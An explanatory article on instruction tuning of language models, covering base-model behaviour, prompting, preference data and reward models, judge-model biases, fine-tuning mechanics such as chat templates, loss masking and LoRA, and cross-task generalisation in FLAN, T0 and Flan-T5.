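# Instruction tuning as a step in aligning language models

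## What does a language model do with a request before instruction tuning?

Instruction tuning is further training of a pre-trained language model on prompts paired with good responses, so that the model answers requests instead of just continuing the text. Developers of chat assistants usually do it right after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from ordinary text. It is part of post-training, which covers all training after that phase, and is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the general method of training a model on example outputs.

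A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. During pre-training the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such predictions:

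P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model uses the same predictions to generate new text, picking a token from its distribution, appending it to the text so far, and repeating. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, developers often train models on 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens. A model with only this training is called a base model.

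The training procedure doesn't mark one piece of text as a request and another as the reply to it. In an example from Lambert's lecture, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The continuation could plausibly come from an article on American politics, but someone who only wanted the name would not need the rest.

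The best-known example of a base model continuing a request instead of answering it is in OpenAI's post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022). OpenAI gave its base model GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." and three similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses how the text would continue if it were on a random web page. On a web page, such a sentence might well belong to a list of exercises or essay topics, where another item is more likely to come next than an answer.

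The extra questions are therefore not errors by the standard of pre-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's post, calls the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and GPT-3 wrote three more story requests in French. In another, the prompt asked what a list was for in a piece of code, and GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as in an exam paper, without choosing one. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the question about code roughly half the time. A base model can continue any request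 in many ways, and some of those continuations are answers.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, sorted the behaviour of base models into four patterns:

- repeating the question;
- inventing further questions, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing;
- adding context related to the question;
- answering, but in a way people do not find useful, for instance incoherently.

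In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a model given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" finished the English sentence instead of translating it. It wrote "The small dog crossed the road."

These examples come from older models, and some newer base models behave differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify each response as an answer or a continuation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise describes Qwen2.5 base models as following instructions well, while other base models follow them poorly.

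The cause is probably the pre-training data. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), citing Qwen's technical report, notes that Alibaba mixed web text with question–answer pairs written by models that had already been tuned. Liu and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 23.8% when four worked examples came first. A model trained only on ordinary text would be expected to do better with the examples. The word "base" in a recent model's name therefore indicates the stage at which the developer stopped training, but the model may still have seen instructions with their answers.

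### Prompting with and without examples

Before instruction tuning, people got useful work out of a base model mainly by prompting, which means writing the input so that the wanted answer is its likely continuation. Putting "Q:" before a question and "A:" after it helps, because text in that form usually continues with an answer. Liu and colleagues tried a longer template describing a conversation between a user who asks and an assistant who solves the problem, and the Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more of the questions with it.

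*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, set out the standard terms for prompting with and without examples. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only a description of the task, such as "Translate English to French:" with "cheese =>" on the next line, an example reproduced in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques. One-shot prompting adds one solved example before the item to be completed. Few-shot prompting adds several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, as many as fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens. None of these methods changes the model's weights. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, and they left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pre-training.

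GPT-3 did better when the prompt included examples of the task. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Even with several examples, it did poorly on some tasks, such as natural language inference, where the model must judge whether one statement follows from another.

A long enough prompt can also turn a base model into something like a chat assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations, totalling 4,600 words, before the user's message. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour. With this prompt, small models did worse on other tasks, while large ones did about as well as before. Askell and colleagues expected the method to have limits. A prompt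 may only lead the model to imitate an honest assistant, so that it falsely implies, for example, that it can book a flight.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between prompted base models and their tuned versions on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a model scores out of 10. The base version of GPT-4, with three examples in its prompt, averaged 6.50, and the tuned GPT-4 of March 2023 averaged 8.99. On the opening question, the two were only a point apart (7.96 and 8.96). Most of the difference came from the follow-up question, where they scored 5.04 and 9.03. Zhao and colleagues suspect the base model did worse there because its prompt contained no example of a follow-up.

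They also found that how a base model picks tokens matters a great deal. A base model from Mistral scored 6.61 with no examples when it always picked the most likely token, under a penalty for repetition, and 7.00 with the three examples. Some of the apparent effect of good examples may therefore come from the sampling settings. The tuned version scored about the same under all the settings they tried.

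### What "aligned with human preferences" means

Papers on instruction tuning often describe its purpose as aligning a model with human preferences, a phrase with a fairly narrow meaning in this literature. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model to follow both the user's explicit instructions and their unstated intentions, such as wanting a true answer. They adopted Askell and colleagues' criteria that an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model clearly attempts the task and asks for details when it needs them. An honest model gives accurate information and expresses appropriate uncertainty, including about its own abilities. A harmless model, among other things, avoids offensive or discriminatory text and declines to assist in dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues concede that these criteria are at least somewhat subjective, and that whoever deploys a model must take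 responsibility for the definition.

Ouyang and colleagues had to simplify the criteria to measure them. Hired raters (the paper calls them labelers) judged helpfulness, although they had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. Measuring honesty would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which nobody could determine, so the team measured whether the statements were true. The team first asked raters whether a response was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how people would use the text, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether the response denigrated a protected class. The criteria also conflict when a user asks for something harmful. The team prioritized helpfulness in training but told raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

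The preferences come from particular people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers also shaped the judgements by writing the instructions and settling doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. A separate group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred the tuned models at about the same rate, so the result does not depend on the original contractors' habits. But OpenAI recruited this group through the same two companies. Ouyang and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the right source of preferences.

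### Demonstrations and comparisons

People can show a model their preferences through demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is an example response that the model learns to reproduce, and a comparison is a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. To write a demonstration, a person has to be able to do the task, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a comparison requires only an opinion about the result. Their textbook includes two answers to the question of whether garlic helps with colds. The preferred answer is that it can help but may make you stink, and the rejected one is that garlic is possibly one of the best natural antibiotics. A demonstration would contain only the preferred answer, with no indication of what was wrong with the other.

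Instruction tuning in the strict sense uses only demonstrations. Preferences affect it only through the choice of examples. Someone decides which prompts to include and what a good response to each looks like, and the model is trained to reproduce that response. Usage varies, however. Zhao and colleagues use "instruction-tuned" for released chat models that had also been trained on comparisons, and Lin and colleagues use "alignment tuning" for both stages together. A finding about "instruction-tuned models" may therefore concern the whole of post-training.

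Training on comparisons commonly goes through a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. To collect the data, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine responses to a prompt; a ranking of four yields six comparisons. The reward model then learns scores that reproduce these choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the two together for a prompt x and responses A and B:

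P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance and a lead of three points about 95%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the raters saw. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution or by running code against tests. This check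 stays valid however far the model moves from its starting point, so Liu and colleagues drop the penalty.

### Win rates and model judges

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers mostly report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's response to another's. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges, but many later studies use a language model because it is faster and cheaper. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this type, has 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge and estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all instructions, so a model compared with itself gets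 50%.

Dubois and colleagues showed how much length alone can change this win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal responses fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for length, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the response, how the two responses differ in length, and how hard the instruction is, then set the length term to zero. With the correction, the same two prompts gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between the model ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of responses, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

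Length is one of several known biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) named three. Judges tended to favour the response in a certain position, usually the first, and the longer response. They may also have favoured their own writing, but the data at the time could not settle this. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, repeated such tests on five models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that position had almost no effect. The effect of length now depended on the judge. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models favoured longer responses, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. In judges that read images as well as text, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found all three biases, and length was a bigger problem than position.

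The largest bias in Soumik's tests was towards markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type). Four of the five judges strongly favoured it over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, whereas two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The gap is wide, though the human sample is tiny. A model that has learned to write tidy lists can gain on its rivals in such a test without improving the content of its answers.

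## How is a model instruction-tuned, step by step?

Suppose one example in an instruction-tuning dataset pairs the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the response "Paris". The training software turns the pair into a single sequence of tokens. The model assigns a probability to each token of the response, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make those tokens more likely. The software repeats this for thousands or millions of examples.

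### The chat template and the mask

The first step is to put the pair into a chat template, a fixed pattern that uses special tokens to mark each speaker's turn. Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning*, a summary of a chapter in the RLHF Book, lists three standard roles: the system (instructions and context for the assistant, usually hidden from the user), the user and the assistant. In the example, the sequence is a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "Paris" and an end-of-turn token. The software then splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. If "Paris" is a single token, the response is two tokens long, including the end-of-turn token.

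Once people use the model, the chat software puts the user's message into the same template, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model generate until it produces the end-of-turn token. Base models often already have a token for the end of a text. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples and introduced a new end-of-turn token because the existing token might carry other meanings from pre-training.

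Next, the software applies a mask that determines which tokens count in training. Usually only the assistant's tokens count, including the one that ends the turn. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes keeping the system and user messages as context but excluding them from the training objective. The model therefore uses the question to predict "Paris" without learning to write the question. The mask also determines which speaker the model learns to imitate. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a model trained to play the user, with the loss computed on the user's messages and the token that ends each one.

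When a conversation has several assistant turns, a developer can train the model on all of them or only on the last one, with everything before it as context. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two tuning runs, one with each method.

### The loss and its gradient

The model predicts each response token from the prompt and the correct earlier tokens of the response, even where it would have written something else itself. This is called teacher forcing. For a prompt x and a response of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

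L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the T response tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an unlikely token adds a lot. Minimising the sum is the same as maximising the probability of the whole response, because that probability is the product of the individual ones.

To see how the loss changes the model, take a single position. The model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

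pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If c is the correct token, the loss at this position is −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its gradient, meaning how fast the loss changes as each score changes, is then

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1 for the correct token, and ∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every other token.

Training moves the scores against the gradient. The correct token's score goes up, and the others go down in proportion to the probability they had. If the correct token has a probability of 0.10, its gradient is −0.90, and the gradients of all the other tokens add up to +0.90. As the correct token's probability approaches 1, these gradients shrink towards zero, so training on examples the model already predicts well hardly changes it.

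The scores depend on the model's weights, so the software uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how each weight affected the loss (backpropagation). It averages the results over a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment.

All of this is the same in pre-training. Jurafsky and Martin note that the instructions serve as additional training data, and that the method counts as supervised because each instruction comes with a correct response. Instruction tuning differs from pre-training in its data, template and mask, and it is much smaller. The instruction-tuning run in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used about 2.2 million examples totalling 3.4 billion tokens, including masked prompts. That is less than 0.1% of 5 trillion tokens, the low end of the usual range for pre-training.

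### A worked example

The table gives invented probabilities for the two tokens of the response, before and after tuning. The losses use natural logarithms.

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| End of turn | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Whole response | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Tuning raises the chance that the model gives exactly this response from about 1 in 500 to nearly 3 in 4.

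About 65% of the fall in the loss comes from learning to produce the end-of-turn token. If tuning had raised only the probability of "Paris", the whole response would still have a probability of 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, because the model would nearly always keep writing after the answer.

A model trained on long responses may need many passes through the data to learn when to stop. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained base models on worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, but about 89% after 32 passes. Unfinished answers have no final result to mark, so models that often failed to stop also scored badly. Models may learn to stop slowly because the end token contributes only one of the thousands of terms in the loss.

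### Typical settings

Training examples differ greatly in length, but a batch normally needs rows of equal length. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centric models, uses rows of 131,072 tokens because 17% of its data consists of questions about long texts. A row that long would be almost entirely filler if it held only the question about France, so developers pack many conversations into one row. The model may then use one conversation to predict the next. Developers can prevent this with a second mask that hides the other conversations in the row, although the developers of the user simulator chose not to.

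Length also affects how much an example counts. The loss in *Jais 3* is an average over all the response tokens in a training step, so a response of 2,000 tokens has 1,000 times the weight of "Paris" and its end token.

*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a family of Hebrew models, shows how far current recipes can differ from one another:

| Recipe | Passes through the data | Peak learning rate | Row length in tokens |
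|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2023) | 15 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,048 |
| *Dicta-LM 3.0* | 10, then 5 on reasoning data | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 65,000 |
| *Olmo Hybrid* | 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 32,000 |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 131,072 |

The learning rate is usually well below that of pre-training, since the aim is to adjust a model that already works. In Mellum2, it peaks at a tenth of the pre-training value. The rate typically rises over a short warm-up, then falls steadily, often to 10% of the peak. Some developers mix in data from earlier training so that the model keeps its general abilities. In Jais 3, a quarter of the tokens come from an earlier phase of training, and in Dicta-LM 3.0, a tenth of the data is pre-training text.

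The number of passes through the data (epochs) is harder to settle. Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the number of weight updates at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on three tests of mathematics and science after 32 passes through 1,600 examples, against 17% after one pass through 51,200. The researchers had chosen the learning rate for the single pass, so it did not favour repetition.

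O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the opposite advice. They trained Qwen and Llama models on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten, and measured validation loss, the loss on examples kept out of training. Replacing two passes' worth of repeated examples with new ones lowered this loss in every comparison. The two results are compatible because the earlier one concerns the accuracy of long chains of reasoning, where finishing at all is a large part of success, and this one concerns how well a model predicts held-out text.

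### All the weights or a small adapter

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the tuned model uses

W + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k

and only A and B change during training. The rank r is small. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026), for instance, compares ranks of 4, 8 and 16. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while its adapter at rank 16 has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. In practice the software also multiplies BA by a constant that sets the size of the change. The developer can store the adapter separately and keep several for one base model.

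The restriction did little harm in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement. When a model judged the responses, LoRA did as well or better. Raising the rank helped up to about 64. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10⁻³, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so someone who switches methods without changing the rate may wrongly conclude that one of them works badly. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) similarly reports that the many proposed variants of LoRA performed about the same once each had a suitable rate. However, O'Neill and colleagues mostly used 5,000 examples of a single task, and a general assistant trained on millions of varied examples might need more capacity than an adapter has.

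### Should the model also learn from the prompt?

Masking the prompt is a convention, but Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, counted the prompt's tokens in the loss too, leaving out only the template markers. This helped most when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. On one dataset of this kind, a Llama 2 model's win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. With LIMA's examples, which have long responses, the win rate barely changed (33.1% and 32.9%).

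Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. A model can soon memorise a short response because it has few tokens, and training on the prompt too gives the model more to predict. In line with this, models trained on LIMA's prompts as well as its responses had a higher loss on the training responses (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on responses from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). Shi and colleagues also tried a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. This protected performance on standard tests, but the model almost stopped following instructions.

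Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tried intermediate weights. They trained 525 models, combining five base models and three datasets with 35 ways of weighting prompt and response tokens. Averaged over five benchmarks, the usual mask was never the best option, and the best weights beat it by about 6.6% on average. But the best of the 35 settings was picked after the results were in, so a developer choosing weights in advance should expect a smaller gain. The gains also ranged from under 1% to 20%. Current recipes such as *Dicta-LM 3.0* still train only on the responses, and there is little evidence that this hurts performance much for large datasets with long responses.

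### Why a worse loss can go with better answers

In the supervised stage of training InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned versions of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through the demonstrations, even though the validation loss was lowest after one. Developers normally stop training when the validation loss starts to rise, since this is the standard sign of overfitting, but here further passes improved both the reward model's scores and the ratings from people. The team used the reward model to select the final version.

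Zhou and colleagues had the same experience with LIMA. They tracked perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which falls from about 22 to 1.2 in the worked example. On held-out answers from the website Stack Exchange, perplexity rose during training, but so did ChatGPT's grades for the model's responses. The team therefore chose versions by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data, using 50 test prompts.

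This probably happens because validation loss measures the probability of one particular response, when many others would be just as good. Suppose the held-out response to the question about France is "It is Paris." Early in training, the model might give "It" a probability of 0.2 as the first token. Later, the model usually answers with just "Paris", and the probability of "It" drops to 0.001. The loss on that token rises from 1.6 to 6.9, although the model's answer is still right and a user may prefer it. Kopiczko and colleagues observed this pattern on a larger scale. With more passes, their models became more certain of their predictions and the validation loss rose substantially, while accuracy on the tests improved.

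Loss can also mislead when a test depends only on which answer is more likely. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions during pre-training. The gap in likelihood between the right option and the wrong ones kept widening after the validation loss began to rise, so the models continued to get better at choosing the right option.

Validation loss can still help in choosing the learning rate and batch size. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only these two settings, runs with a lower loss generally produced better-rated responses, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relationship did not hold when they varied the number of passes over the training data. It was also unreliable between model families. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but gave worse answers. *EvoLM* (2025) found almost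 no correlation between validation perplexity and accuracy across a range of post-trained models.

The loss is therefore an indirect measure of alignment. It measures how well the model predicts each token of a demonstration written by a person or another model, given the correct earlier tokens, whereas raters judge a complete response that the model wrote by itself. The loss also doesn't reflect which errors matter to a user, because a wrong date and an unusual synonym add the same amount to it if the model gave the expected tokens the same probability.

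Ratings can also miss a decline in other skills. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, models got worse at following other instructions as training continued to eight passes, even though their scores on the trained task held steady or rose. On IFEval, which tests whether responses meet explicit requirements such as a word limit, a Qwen model tuned on customer-support data fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. Using LoRA did not prevent the decline. The model had scored about 0.78 before this tuning, so it could already follow instructions, unlike a base model learning to do so for the first time.

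## Why did training on some tasks help with tasks the model had never seen?

Tuning a model on a single task for a long time can make it worse at following other instructions. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups found that tuning on many tasks at once could instead make models better at tasks missing from the tuning data. Researchers call this improvement cross-task generalisation. It matters because no dataset can cover everything that users ask for.

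In this research, a task is a type of language problem, such as translation or judging whether a film review is positive. A task counts as unseen if it was not in the tuning data, although the pre-training data may have included something like it. For example, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) mentions websites that list trivia questions with their answers, which amount to training data for question answering.

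### Natural Instructions

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, took instructions that researchers had written for paid crowdworkers and put them into a common layout, with a definition of the task, things to avoid, and examples of right and wrong answers. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples.

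The team tuned BART, a model with only 140 million weights, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. BART scored 32 when trained and tested with the instructions, and 13 when given only the inputs. The lower score is a weak baseline, since a paragraph with no instruction doesn't indicate whether the model should write a question about it or correct its grammar.

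GPT-3, which is more than 1,000 times as large as BART, scored 24 with the same instructions and no further tuning. But that comparison depended on the prompt. When Mishra and colleagues removed the wrong answers from the instructions, GPT-3 rose to 44 and BART only to 35. Both scores were far below the average of 66 that BART reached when the team trained it directly on each test task.

When BART was given instructions, it also did better on new tasks the more tasks it had trained on, but extra training tasks made no clear difference without instructions.

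### FLAN

The name "instruction tuning" comes from Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), who tried the idea on a much larger model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They created FLAN by tuning LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights, on 62 existing datasets. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that phrased the task in different ways, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. For classification tasks, the prompt also listed the permitted answers.

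To make sure that a test task was new to the model, the team sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task type and held out whole clusters. Before testing natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), they removed every inference dataset from the tuning data. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are similar. Each held-out cluster therefore needed its own tuned model.

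Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was larger, with 175 billion weights. On 10 of the datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them. These counts use the prompt template that did best on separate development data for each dataset, so a user who typed the first wording that came to mind could expect somewhat worse results. Comparing FLAN with its base model, LaMDA-PT, is a fairer measure of what tuning added. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT with GPT-3's prompts because it could not follow plain instructions, and FLAN did better on most datasets.

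Wei and colleagues then ran ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time. In one, they held out inference, commonsense reasoning and questions answered from memory, and tuned the model on one to seven of the other clusters. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Each cluster also brought more datasets, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. It also doesn't show which cluster was most useful, because the team added them in a fixed order.

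Another ablation tested whether training on many tasks would be enough without instructions. One model was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation. Another was trained with the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out task clusters, so the gain did not come merely from training on many tasks. The first model was at a disadvantage because it was tested with instructions, which its training had not included. But the second model did worse than FLAN even when it was tested with dataset names, as in its training.

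### Why small models got worse, then better

Wei and colleagues also tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights. The two largest improved substantially on held-out tasks, while the three smaller ones did worse than before tuning. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, whereas a large one would have room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

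Instruction tuning can also help smaller models with unseen tasks. Within weeks of FLAN, Sanh and colleagues published T0, a model with 11 billion weights. They trained it without four types of task: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and choosing between senses of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, though it was about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size. A version with 3 billion weights also improved.

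Google later extended FLAN's data to 1,836 tasks, in a collection called Flan 2022. Hyung Won Chung and colleagues used it to tune PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, and the much smaller T5 models, producing Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5. Flan-T5 comes in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion weights (*Transformer models*, 2023). *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tuned all five sizes of T5 on random sets of 8 to 1,836 tasks and tested them on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects that was not part of the tuning data. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model stopped improving before the full set. The model with 250 million weights kept improving beyond several hundred tasks, which should not have happened if 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion.

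The difference may come from how the models were built and pre-trained. FLAN, like GPT-3, is a decoder-only model, so each token can draw only on earlier ones. T0 and Flan-T5 are encoder-decoder models, in which one part reads the whole prompt in both directions and another writes the answer. Google pre-trained T5 mainly to fill in passages cut from a text (masked pre-training), then more briefly on ordinary next-token prediction.

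Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They pre-trained several kinds of model on the same 168 billion tokens and tuned them all on T0's data. The table gives the models' accuracy on T0's held-out tasks, where guessing would score 41.7%.

| Model | Pre-training | Accuracy after tuning |
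|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, 4.8 billion weights | Next-token prediction | 51.4% |
| Decoder-only, 4.8 billion weights | Masked | 50.3% |
| Encoder-decoder, 11 billion weights | Predicting the rest of a text | 45.8% |
| Encoder-decoder, 11 billion weights | Masked | 60.6% |

The combination used in T5 was clearly the best, but neither the architecture nor masked pre-training helped on its own. The ordinary decoder-only model also rose from 42.4% to 51.4%, though it was smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model that got worse in Wei and colleagues' FLAN experiment. The T5 design can therefore explain why T0 gained so much, but not why FLAN's small models got worse.

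The data are a more likely cause. T0's prompts came from 36 contributors, who were encouraged to be creative. One prompt, for example, is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora asking whether two questions can be merged. When Sanh and colleagues raised the average number of prompts per dataset from one to 5.7, the median score rose on 8 of 11 held-out datasets. FLAN gained almost nothing from extra templates, perhaps because its templates were more alike.

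Better data also helped when the model stayed the same. Longpre and colleagues tuned a T5 model with 3 billion weights on the 2021 FLAN data and on the 2022 collection. Its MMLU score without examples was 41.4% with the older data and 50.3% with the newer. Removing only the reversed tasks from the 2022 data lowered the score to 41.7%. Training on a mix of prompts with and without worked examples improved results on both kinds of prompt. Longpre and colleagues don't report the model's score before tuning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the older data did any harm.

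The amount of tuning also differed. FLAN's 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each come to about 250 million tokens, while Wang and colleagues used 13 billion. A small model might need longer tuning before training on some tasks helps with others, but none of these experiments varied the length of tuning.

### Where the instructions were redundant

FLAN gained little on tasks that resembled its pre-training. On seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun reference, most of which involved finishing a sentence or paragraph, it beat its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning isn't useful when the task is the same as predicting the next words, because the instruction is redundant.

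T0 had trouble with the same kind of test. It did worse than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, and on Winogrande, which tests understanding of pronouns. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93%. The low score had therefore come from the wording of the prompt, and T0 still had much of the ability needed for the task. Removing the instructions made no substantial difference on Winogrande, so unnecessary instructions don't explain every low score.

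### Reading instructions or learning the answer format?

The obvious explanation for cross-task generalisation is that the models learned to read instructions, and so could read new ones. FLAN's ablation without instructions supports this. So does Natural Instructions, in which Mishra and colleagues raised BART's score on unseen classification tasks from 7 to 50 by adding the task definition to a one-sentence prompt. But definitions of classification tasks usually list the permitted labels, so a model could gain a lot by learning to answer with one of them, even if it ignored everything else.

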